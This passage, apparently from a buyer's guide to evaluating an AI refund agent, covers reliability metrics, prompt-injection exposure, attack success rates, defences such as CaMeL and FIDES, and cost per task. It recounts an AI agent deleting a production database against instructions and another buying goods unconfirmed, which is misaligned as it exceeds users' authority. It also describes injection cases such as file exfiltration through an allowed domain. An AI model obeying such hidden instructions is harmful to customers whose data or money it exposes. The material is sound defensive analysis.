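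The last column matters more than the first. An overconfident agent might report 90% confidence on cases it gets right only half the time, and a threshold based on that number would let them all through. The failure rate is also uncertain, because four failures in the 168 remaining cases give a 95% interval of about 1% to 6%. The retailer should set the threshold using these cases, then test it unchanged on others that its engineers haven't seen.

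If the success rates are nearly equal in every band, as the τ-bench results suggest they may be, the retailer should drop the threshold and rely on rules about the type of case. It could also run the agent on a few hundred more past refunds and fit a simple model that predicts failure from the order value, the payment method and the number of items. The paper describes self-rating as the only method open to ordinary users of frontier models, partly because a trained predictor of failures needs labelled examples, but that seems too pessimistic for a retailer with thousands of past refunds and a record of what its clerks decided.

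### How bad the failures are

For safety, the study multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the breach is:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. GPT-5.2 broke a rule in 5.1% of its airline runs, with an average severity of 0.625, so its score is 1 − 0.051 × 0.625 = 0.968.

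Overall reliability is the plain average of the other three dimensions:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because the worst harms are rare, and good scores elsewhere would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look excellent on average. They treat any decline in safety as a violation of a separate, hard constraint. Claude 3 Haiku's results show why a buyer should look beyond the overall score. The model scored 0.70 for reliability, although it broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs and failed four tasks in five.

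The same objection applies to the safety score, which is also an average. An agent that wiped a database in one run out of 100 and behaved perfectly in the rest would score 0.99, higher than GPT-5.2. The severity scale is also compressed, so the worst possible violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. The instructions to the GPT-4o judge place leaks of personal data in a range that the formula weights as medium. The retailer needs a count of each kind of violation and a written description of the worst case.

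Recent models break fewer rules, and high-severity violations were rare on τ-bench. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. This matters more for a refund agent, which makes payment decisions all day, than for an airline's general assistant, where it is one of many possible errors.

Suppose nine of the retailer's 12 failures were unjustified refusals and three were payments the policy excludes. A clerk reads every refusal before it goes out, so most of the nine would probably do little harm. Nobody checks the payments before they go out. At the same rate, the agent would make 150 wrong payments a month, worth up to $30,000 in total, and the memo should list that amount separately. Rabanser and colleagues draw the same distinction between augmentation, where a person reviews what the agent produces, and automation, where the agent's output is final. The refund agent does both,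 so its small payments need a stricter pass mark than its draft refusals. The study doesn't suggest a pass mark for either.

### Replit, Operator and the New York City chatbot

The study opens with three public failures. In 2025, an AI coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. That year, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, also bought a Washington Post columnist a dozen eggs for $31 without his confirmation. In 2024, reporters found that New York City's official chatbot was giving businesses illegal advice.

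Rabanser and colleagues conclude that systematic testing with their metrics could have identified each weakness before release. They match the Replit deletion to harm severity and robustness to rewording, the Operator purchase to rule compliance and variation in the agent's steps, and the chatbot's advice to calibration and outcome consistency. But they didn't run the metrics on any of the three systems. They chose measures to fit known failures, and with twelve available, almost any failure will fit one.

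The claim is most convincing for Operator. Having the agent shop and checking whether it asks before paying is a direct test for the fault, and would probably reveal it if it happened often.

Whether repeated testing would have caught Replit's database deletion depends on how rare that failure was. If an agent does something disastrous once in 1,000 runs, running each of 26 tasks five times has only a 12% chance of showing it. Rewording the instruction might have exposed the weakness sooner, but removing the agent's permission to delete the database would have prevented the loss without any test.

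The New York case is the weakest match. A chatbot that gives every shopkeeper the same illegal advice would pass the consistency test. Measuring its calibration would require the correct legal answers, and anyone who had those could have counted the chatbot's errors directly.

Researchers would get better evidence by scoring many agents before release, predicting which would cause serious incidents, and then checking whether those predictions came true. They would also have to count the agents that scored badly but caused no trouble, because a warning that applies to every agent doesn't help a buyer choose.

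The retailer can still use the three failures as test cases. It can switch off the $200 check in the sandbox, leave the limit in the agent's written instructions, and count how often the agent tries to pay more. It can have a simulated customer ask how much a refund would be, and see whether the agent pays before anyone has requested one. It can also ask the same question about the returns policy in ten different wordings and compare every answer with the policy itself.

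## Exposure to prompt injection

So far the retailer has counted only accidents. An attacker will look for the one email in a thousand that makes the agent pay or reveal something it shouldn't, and can then send that email again. The retailer can learn almost nothing about this risk from how well the agent handles ordinary cases, even a large number of them, so the memo needs separate tests and a separate entry for it.

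The attacker's main method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Developers call an attack direct if it comes from the person typing to the model, and indirect if the text arrives through a tool that reads a source such as a web page or an inbox. The refund agent works for the retailer, so all customer emails count as outside material, including honest ones.

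### Why a model can't dependably separate instructions from data

Database programmers dealt with a similar problem long ago. If a website pastes a customer's name into a database command, a malicious customer can instead type text that the database runs as part of the command. The standard fix is to send the command and the name separately, so the database treats the name only as data.

A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. The harness joins the retailer's instructions, the refund policy, the order record and the customer's email into one sequence of text, and the model generates its response from all of it. Markers show where each part begins, but they are also text, and the model has only learned from examples to give some parts more authority than others. Training can make a model very likely to ignore commands in an email, but some unusual wording may still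 get through. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that models cannot reliably tell data from instructions, according to SuperAlign, a security vendor.

The retailer's agent is harder to protect because customers' emails are supposed to influence it. "Please refund the jacket to my card" comes from an outsider, but the agent should act on it if the policy allows. A filter that deleted every request would leave the agent with nothing to do. The agent therefore has to judge which requests the sender is entitled to make, and an attacker writes the email to distort that judgment. Attacks also have no fixed form that security software can search for. Carter Rees, an executive at the firm Reputation, told VentureBeat that they share no signature with known malware.

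*OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI now compares prompt injection to social engineering, in which a con artist deceives an employee. The comparison is useful because companies don't rely on training alone to stop con artists, but also limit how much money one deceived employee can send.

Schneier (2026) goes further in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writing that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case. A reader replied that the paper Schneier linked to is about jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its rules, and that a different kind of model might separate trusted from untrusted text. The objection seems fair, but the retailer can't yet buy such a model.

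### Mapping the refund agent's exposure

Engineers map an agent's exposure by listing every source of text that an outsider can write, all the private data the agent can access, and every channel through which information or money can leave. They can start from the tools in the register of actions. The obvious entries take a few minutes to list, while the entries in the last column take most of the work.

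| Part of the map | Obvious entries | Entries that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Email bodies, subject lines and attachments | Delivery notes and gift messages that customers typed at checkout, text inside photos, couriers' comments |
| Private data | The customer's name, address and orders | Staff notes about suspected fraud, the agent's own instructions and limits |
| Outward channels | Replies to customers, refunds | Recommendations to clerks, case notes that other software reads, links that open when a clerk views a draft |

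Delivery notes show why the map has to trace text to its author. Strangers write them, but they are stored in the retailer's own order database, which engineers tend to trust.

The channels through which an agent can send data out need the same care. VentureBeat describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, days after its launch. Cowork ran in a sandbox that blocked most internet addresses but allowed Anthropic's own. A hidden instruction in a planted file made the agent send a user's confidential files out through Anthropic's address. An engineer who listed only the obvious channels, such as email, would have missed this one.

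The map also shows where a control depends on something an outsider can fake. The harness opens only orders from the sender's own account, but people can forge the sender's address on an email. The retailer should send every reply to the address in the customer's account, not the one on the incoming message. A forger could then cause the real customer to get a confusing email, but would not receive that customer's data.

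### Willison's three-part test and Meta's Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, proposed a quick test in 2025. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, because an attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to give the agent instructions or no way to receive the data.

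Meta's Agents Rule of Two, also from 2025, broadens the last condition. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change anything or communicate externally. If it needs all three, Meta says it should not act autonomously without a person's approval or some other reliable validation.

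The refund agent has all three properties under either test because it reads strangers' emails, sees their orders, and sends money and messages. Both tests give a clear warning, and someone who knows nothing about machine learning can apply them in a minute.

Almost any agent that answers customers will fail both Willison's test and Meta's rule, so neither helps the retailer choose between a careful design and a careless one. Willison's test also covers only stolen data. An agent with no private data could still pay money to anyone who wrote the right email. Meta's rule covers payments, but as Willison pointed out when Meta published it, an agent with only two of the listed properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads untrusted input and can make changes could wreck a price list.

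The retailer's case depends on whether its safeguards count as "reliable validation" under Meta's exception. The retailer's harness checks each small refund in code, which might qualify. A second model that flags suspicious emails probably wouldn't, because an attacker could try to deceive that model too.

### Reading an attack success rate

Developers publish attack success rates in their system cards, and a vendor may offer the retailer one of these as evidence of safety. The first thing to check is whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that 0.56% of attempts succeeded in its coding tests. But the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 13 of them, so a vendor could truthfully report either 0.56% or 33% from the same test.

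The rate also depends on the surface (the kind of input and tools the agent uses), the number of attempts, whether extra safeguards are running, and whether the attacker can adapt. The main published figures for 2026 differ on all four.

| Model and surface | Attacker | Extra safeguards | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | Adaptive | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
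| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | Adaptive | On | 9.7% | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Adaptive | Off | 31.5% | 63% within 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Adaptive | On (auto mode) | 0.08% | 0.8% within 10 |
| Claude Opus 5, mixed tasks | Fixed list of 1,130 attacks | Off | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | Same list | Whatever the public service includes | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
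| GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks | Fixed list of 1,810 attacks | On | Not stated | 8.5% within 15 |

The figures for computer use, where the model operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, come from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6. In the same card, no attack on that model succeeded in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts without safeguards. The 78.6% for computer use is much higher but imprecise. It matches 11 successes out of 14, and Anthropic's later card uses 14 scenarios for computer use. If the Opus 4.6 card also used 14, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 92%.

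Reported attack success rates depend heavily on which safeguards the vendor used. For Opus 4.8 in a browser, VentureBeat quotes the original card's figure of 0.5% with safeguards, while the Opus 5 card gives 0.08% for the same model. The later figure is for auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of protections, and represents one success in 1,290 attempts. Older safeguards were much less effective. Anthropic's chart published with Opus 4.5 shows the browser attack success rate falling from 8.0% to only 7.6% with the first version and to 1.4% with the next.

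The retailer may have none of these protections. Anthropic ships them in products such as Cowork, but the retailer's harness calls the model through the programming interface, and VentureBeat advises buyers to assume that a model reached that way comes without them. Unless the retailer adds its own filters or gets a written assurance from the vendor, the "off" column applies.

Testing against a fixed list of attacks allows a fair comparison between models, but a developer can train against the kinds of attack on the list. The results can also be misleading about how well a defence will hold up against attackers who adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Anthropic's cards cite, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations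 of most defences had found success rates near zero.

Both fixed lists in the table come from Gray Swan, a security firm that builds them from public contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such contest. Its co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, so the test is less one-sided than a developer's own, though it isn't fully independent of the firms it ranks. Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on several models, and the scenarios involve irreversible harm such as stolen data and unauthorized payments.

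The choice of list changes the results. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% on the shorter list in Anthropic's card and 27.0% on the longer list in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's rate on the longer list was 8.5%, so it is clearly harder to hijack than Sol. These figures don't show how Astra compares with Opus 5, because Opus 5's 2.0% was measured on the shorter and apparently easier list, without extra safeguards.

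Even the ranking of one company's models can reverse between tests. On Gray Swan's list, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models, with an attack success rate of 20.0%, against 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The order was the opposite on OpenAI's own indirect attacks, for which TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. OpenAI's Astra card instead reports the defender's success rate, which is 96.23% for Sol and 99.79% for Astra. A reader who missed the change of measure could badly misjudge these results.

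Some of Sol's other results differ even more. It failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. In another OpenAI test, where an agent on a browsing task could reach a simulated message board full of improper instructions, Sol followed them in 52% of samples. OpenAI had repeatedly revised that test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't estimate how often it would occur in ordinary use. But a vendor who says that Sol "resists 99.95% of attacks" would be quoting the direct-attack test, which resembles a refund inbox the least.

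Newer models aren't always safer. No coding attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6, but 7.03% succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting. The attacker had probably improved by then, but VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's own card also reported worse coding results for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.7. Extended thinking doesn't reliably protect against attacks either. Turning it off raised Opus 4.8's attack success rate from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. The retailer's injection tests should therefore use the same thinking setting as the live agent.

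### Why 15 attempts are not 15 independent chances

If each attempt succeeded with probability p and had nothing to do with the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Sol, with p = 0.031 and n = 15, the formula gives 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The formula also overestimates the rates for other models, including Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 rates come from an older Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

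| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios. Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. With extended thinking, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. If those successes had been independent, they should have occurred in about nine of the 14 scenarios, but all 15 occurred in one.

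A lower number than the formula predicts may not be good news for a particular buyer. Many patterns would fit Sol's results. As an illustration, suppose 78% of scenarios are immune and each attempt succeeds 14% of the time in the other 22%. Across all scenarios, an attacker would then get through about 3% of the time on one attempt and 20% of the time within 15. But a company whose agent was in the vulnerable group would face a 90% chance of being hijacked within 15 attempts, and the published average would not show which group it was in. The retailer deploys one agent in one setting, so it can't average its risk with anyone else's.

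Real attackers who see the agent's reply can also learn from it and improve the next email, whereas the attempts on a fixed list don't build on earlier ones. One of Schneier's readers noted that a model's weights stay the same until the developer updates them, so an attack that works today will probably work tomorrow.

### Whether browsers have nearly solved it

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic tested the model in 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. No attack succeeded with auto mode on.

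There are good reasons to take this seriously. Auto mode has two layers. One checks incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, and the other blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both. Anthropic also let its attackers refine their attacks on the test scenarios themselves and keep trying after repeated failures, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Only about eight months earlier, the best rate in Anthropic's browser tests had been 1.4%.

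But the zero success rate is mostly evidence about auto mode. Without auto mode, attackers succeeded on 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5; with it, they succeeded on none against either model. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a remark that Willison (2026) reposted, but the smaller Sonnet 5 did better in the browser test without auto mode, at 0.93%. A company that buys Opus 5 through the API would not get auto mode, so it could not rely on the zero result.

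The test is also small. No scenarios were broken out of 129, so by the rule of three the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 2.3%. That bound assumes the scenarios are a random sample of the web, but Anthropic selected them. Ten attempts is also far fewer than the 200 in the coding test. Anthropic normally also pays outsiders to attack its latest model live, but it had not yet set up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the card.

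OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which dates from Opus 4.5, called it "far from a solved problem". These warnings are compatible with the new results. OpenAI, the NCSC and Schneier are warning that nobody has a guarantee against injection, even though attacks now succeed much less often in Anthropic's tests. Schneier also writes that developers are getting much better at blocking injection in specific cases.

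One result is encouraging for email, the case that concerns the retailer. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his assistant and make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, the model that attackers broke in 78.6% of computer-use scenarios, and its only stated defence was a short list of rules in its instructions. The rule of three would put the true success rate below 0.05% if the attempts were independent, but they surely weren't, since many of the roughly 2,000 participants will have tried the same ideas.

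Willison found the result impressive but still wouldn't recommend any production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. The refund agent sends payments that the retailer can't reverse, so a strict reading of his advice rules it out. To deploy it anyway, the retailer has to show that the harness would keep the damage small even if the model were completely fooled.

### Designs that limit the damage

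Filters are useful but don't stop every attack. According to VentureBeat, Meta's LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks. The retailer would have no control over which attacks still got through. Measures that work regardless of what the model writes are more dependable.

Narrow permissions come first because they are the simplest defense. TechRepublic describes an experiment on Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office. OpenAI's automated attacker got it to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. Code that rejected prices below cost would have prevented the bad sale, and denying the agent permission to cancel other people's orders would have prevented the cancellation. The refund agent can't change orders or prices. TechRepublic also advises using code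 to check each tool call against what the customer is allowed to do.

When recipients are fixed, the model doesn't choose them. The payment tool takes an order number, looks up the card that paid for the order and sends the refund there. It has no field for a card number, so even an attacker who controls every word the model produces can, at worst, get a real purchase refunded to the card that paid for it. The reply address works the same way.

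The transaction caps already in the register of actions limit what is left.

A more ambitious approach is to keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models and an ordinary program. The first model receives only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short piece of code. The second extracts facts from the untrusted material but has no tools. The program carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any step that would break a rule, such as sending a document to an address that came from an email.

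In the retailer's version, the plan would always be to find the order, compare the claim with the policy, pay or refuse, and confirm. The reading model would fill in a form with the order number, the item and the type of damage. A hidden instruction in the email could put a wrong value on the form, but it couldn't add a step to the plan. Since the steps hardly vary, the retailer's engineers could write the plan themselves and leave out the first model.

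Microsoft's FIDES has a similar aim. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as using information flow control to prevent indirect injection deterministically, meaning by fixed rules instead of a model's judgment. The system labels each piece of data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and anything computed from it inherits the labels. A rule can then block a payment whose amount comes from untrusted text, or a message to an outsider that contains confidential text.

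These designs have drawbacks. On AgentDojo, the agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. Someone also has to write the rules, and a strict rule will block some legitimate work. The designs suit routine refunds better than disputes, where the next step depends on what the customer says, but the retailer has already decided to send long disputes to staff.

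None of these controls can detect a lie either, which the memo already lists as a remaining risk. In the retailer's accounts, a successful injection on a small refund looks almost the same as a successful lie about a torn jacket, because each costs the price of one order. This similarity is a sign that the controls are working, because an attacker who hijacks the agent gains nothing that an ordinary fraudster couldn't get by making up a story.

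### The retailer's estimate

The retailer hires a tester to attack the agent in the sandbox. The tester devises 25 kinds of attack and sends 20 versions of each, changing the wording in response to what the agent does. The attacks arrive through every source on the map, including attachments and delivery notes. An attempt succeeds if the agent requests a payment that the policy excludes or puts private data into a message that shouldn't contain it, even if the harness then blocks the action. Blocked attempts count because the test is meant to measure how often an attack fools the model, and the harness needs a separate test.

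None of the 500 attempts succeeds. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3/500, or 0.6% per attempt. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 emails in a month are hostile. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most

1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰ = 26%

So even if no attack succeeds in the test, the true rate could still be high enough for one to succeed about every four months. It may also be far lower, and the retailer could narrow the range with more tests. If 3,000 attempts all failed, the bound would be 0.1%, and the monthly chance of a successful attack would be at most 5%. Irarrázaval's 6,000 emails cost $500 in model use, so at a similar price 3,000 would cost about $250, plus the tester's time.

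The bound holds only if the attempts are independent, and twenty versions of one idea are likely to fail together. If the correlation between versions of the same attack is 0.5, the formula for effective sample size shows that the 500 attempts provide about as much information as 48 independent ones, and the bound rises to around 6%. The tester should therefore try more kinds of attack before trying more versions of each. The 50 hostile emails won't be independent either. If none of the attackers knows a method that works, a month may pass without incident, but if one finds a method and shares it, many of the 50 may succeed.

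The retailer can put an upper bound on its losses. At 0.6%, it should expect at most 0.3 successful attacks a month, which would cost $60 at $200 each. That is far less than the cost of the 150 wrong payments a month that the agent might make by accident. Losses would be higher if attackers shared a method that worked. If normal refunds come to $15,000 a day and the daily limit is $17,000, attackers could take $2,000 on an ordinary day before the harness stopped paying, and more on a day with fewer normal refunds. Their refunds would also use up the allowance for honest customers, so the retailer should treat any day that reaches the limit as an incident, even if every refund looks valid.

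The $200 cap doesn't limit the harm from a data leak. The agent could still reveal a customer's home address, and if that customer is hiding from a violent former partner, no amount of money might make up for the harm. The retailer can't take the address back. A 26% monthly chance would be intolerable here, so the protection can't depend on the model's resistance to injection. The harness opens one customer's account per case, sends confirmations from a fixed template, directs every reply to the address on file, and holds any other message for a clerk. A leak to a stranger would then require both the model and one of those controls to fail.

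The retailer should test each control by having the agent try, in the sandbox, to open another customer's order or write to a different address, and checking that the harness blocks each attempt. The memo can then report the possible losses of money and data separately. The retailer could lose $200 per refund, up to the daily limit, and one customer's record per case. If it later lets the agent search all orders at once, the possible data loss would grow to the whole customer database, while the possible loss of money would stay the same.

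## What a completed task costs

The retailer pays for every call to the model and for the clerks and controls that limit the agent's errors. The memo has to show whether the agent still costs less than a clerk once the retailer includes all these expenses.

### Why long cases cost so much more

Developers charge for the use of a model by the token, which is a short piece of text. Anthropic estimates that a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Input tokens are the text the harness sends to the model, and output tokens are the text the model writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

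Because the model keeps no memory between calls, the harness has to send the whole history again at every step. The retailer therefore pays for the customer's first email on the first call, the second call and every call after that. If the first call contains B tokens and each step adds g more, the calls contain B, B + g, B + 2g and so on. Over n steps, these add up to

total input = nB + g × n(n − 1)/2

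Suppose the instructions, tool descriptions, refund policy and email come to 6,000 tokens, each step adds 1,500, and the model writes 300 tokens per step. Twenty steps then use 120,000 + 285,000 = 405,000 input tokens, which cost $1.62. The 6,000 output tokens cost another $0.12, for a total of $1.74. The last call contains only 34,500 input tokens, so the retailer has paid for each of them about 12 times on average.

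With these numbers, the cost in dollars of a case with n calls simplifies to 0.003n² + 0.027n. Because of the squared term, doubling the number of calls more than triples the cost for any case that starts with more than nine. A simple torn-jacket refund might need only five calls and cost 21 cents.

Prompt caching reduces the cost of rereading because the developer stores text it has already processed and charges less when the harness sends it again. For Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, slightly more than ordinary input, and each later reading costs $0.20 per million. The last column below assumes that the harness stores each piece of text once and rereads it from the cache at every later step.

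| Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 127,500 | $0.57 | $0.18 |
| 20 | 405,000 | $1.74 | $0.37 |
| 40 | 1,410,000 | $5.88 | $0.83 |
| 80 | 5,220,000 | $21.36 | $2.12 |

Caching cuts the cost of a 20-step case by almost 80%, but the retailer may not get the full saving. If a customer takes a day to answer a question, the stored text expires and the harness has to store the history again, which costs about ten cents if it happens halfway through a 20-step case. A harness that puts the current time at the top of every prompt can lose the whole saving, because the prompt no longer matches the stored text. The retailer uses the uncached cost of $1.74 in its estimate until it has measured how often the cache works.

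### The full cost of a refund

Model use is only part of the cost of a case:

cost per case = model use + review + failure rate × repair

The retailer's clerks cost $30 an hour, so a typical 12-minute case costs $6 without the agent. By the retailer's estimate, reading refusals and non-standard replies takes clerks two minutes a case on average, or $1.00. About 6% of cases fail, and it expects a repair to take 24 minutes, or $12. The total is

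$1.74 + $1.00 + 0.06 × $12 = $3.46

This is also the cost per completed task if clerks repair every failure, because every case then ends correctly. If the retailer abandoned the failed cases, the figure would be $2.74 / 0.94 = $2.91, but it would look better only because some customers never got their refund. Failures that nobody notices also make the figure look better. *Moore's Law And The Price Of A Useful Answer*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, sensibly recommends counting the cost of a problem that stays solved, including repeat contacts, escalations and corrections.

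At $3.46 a case, the agent saves $2.54, or about $24,000 a month over 9,500 cases. The next table changes one assumption at a time until the saving disappears.

| Assumption | Retailer's estimate | Value at which the agent costs $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | $1.74 | $4.28 |
| Review | $1.00, or 2 minutes | $3.54, or 7 minutes |
| Failure rate | 6% | 27% |
| Repair | $12 | $54 |

A smaller percentage rise in model use than in any other cost would erase the saving, but the harness can measure model use exactly and caching would lower its cost. The comparison depends most on review time. Nobody has yet reviewed this agent's work at full volume, and a manager can meet the estimate by hurrying the clerks, which would make their checks less thorough. If the retailer required a clerk to approve every payment, and a proper check took seven minutes, the agent would save nothing.

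The $12 covers only a clerk's time, not money the retailer fails to recover. Based on the reliability test, the retailer might make about 150 wrong payments a month. It normally refunds $15,000 a day over about 333 cases, an average of $45 each. At that average, the wrong payments would add 71 cents a case and bring the total to $4.17. If fraudsters pushed them all to the $200 cap, the total would be $6.62, more than a clerk costs. Clerks also pay some false claims, so the retailer should estimate their errors the same way before comparing the two costs.

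The estimate also affects the confidence threshold. When the retailer chose to send cases below 85% confidence to clerks, it assumed that a repair takes five times as long as the case itself and so costs $30. If repairs cost $12, sending those 1,100 cases a month to clerks costs $6,600 and saves only about $4,700 in repairs, so the total rises from $3.46 to $3.66. If repairs cost $30, the threshold saves more than it costs. The retailer may want to keep the threshold even if repairs cost $12, because some of the failures it prevents are wrong payments. The pilot should record actual repair times before the memo uses either figure.

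The agent could still cost more than the formula suggests, because the formula leaves out engineers, monitoring and repeated tests. Every $9,500 a month spent on those adds $1 to each case. It may also be fairer to compare the agent with a clerk who uses an AI assistant. Eurasia Review cites a study of 5,172 customer-support workers who resolved 15% more issues an hour on average with AI help. With the same gain, a clerk's case would cost about $5.22, plus the price of the assistant.

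### Whether a dearer model is worth it

Researchers were slow to report what their agents cost. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that agent evaluations must control for cost, and plotted accuracy on short programming problems against the price of running each agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy and cost on a much larger scale, using 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total.

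The cost-accuracy frontier for each benchmark shows which agents give the best accuracy available for the money. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. Paying for more reasoning did not reliably help either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy.

The harness also affected the cost. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Both the model and the harness differed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. General-purpose harnesses cost less than specialized ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, but they were usually less accurate. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings will have changed. Buyers probably still can't rely on a model's price to indicate its value in a particular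 job, because nothing forces the two to match.

Each failed case costs $12 to repair, so each percentage point of success saves an average of 12 cents a case. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5 and would bring the cost of model use down to $0.87 if it took the same number of steps. It would then be cheaper overall if it failed on fewer than about 13% of cases, or about 10% after counting an average $45 loss on the quarter of failures that are wrong payments. Sonnet may take more steps, however, so the retailer has to run it on its own cases and compare the total costs. Sonnet would also have to meet the 85% pass mark in each band.

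### Whether tasks are getting cheaper

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. But newer models often use many more tokens on each task, which can cancel part of the fall. Today's estimate may therefore still matter, even if a vendor argues that prices are falling too fast for it to be useful.

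*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) allowed for this by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the prices at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics questions still fell by a factor of five to ten a year among the best-value models. But the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. For software engineering, the subject closest to an agent's work, the paper had only 21 data points, and its estimate was much less certain.

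Epoch AI later estimated that prices had fallen by a factor of 13 each year since 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. That estimate also accounts for the number of tokens used. *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, gives an example from a test of doctoral-level science. An OpenAI model from early 2025 reached a certain score at $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at $0.0004 a question.

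*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall. For models with equal estimated capability, it puts the fall in list price per token at about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The index did not fall in the last seven of those months. An earlier version also reported a fall in the price per completed task, but the November version withdraws that result. Its estimates of the change in price per task range from a fall to a rise, and every interval includes zero.

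Zhu's result doesn't show that the price per task has stopped falling. The study used a single count of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, for all earlier months. It also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's data, so it can't test Epoch AI's estimate.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring prices for different kinds of buyer. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues track a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. A company that keeps the same model gets little of that saving. Zhu found that individual models' prices fell by only about 7% a year. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, still costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, long after better models became available for much less. The 20-step refund would cost $6.53 on that model, which is more than it costs to have a clerk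 process it.

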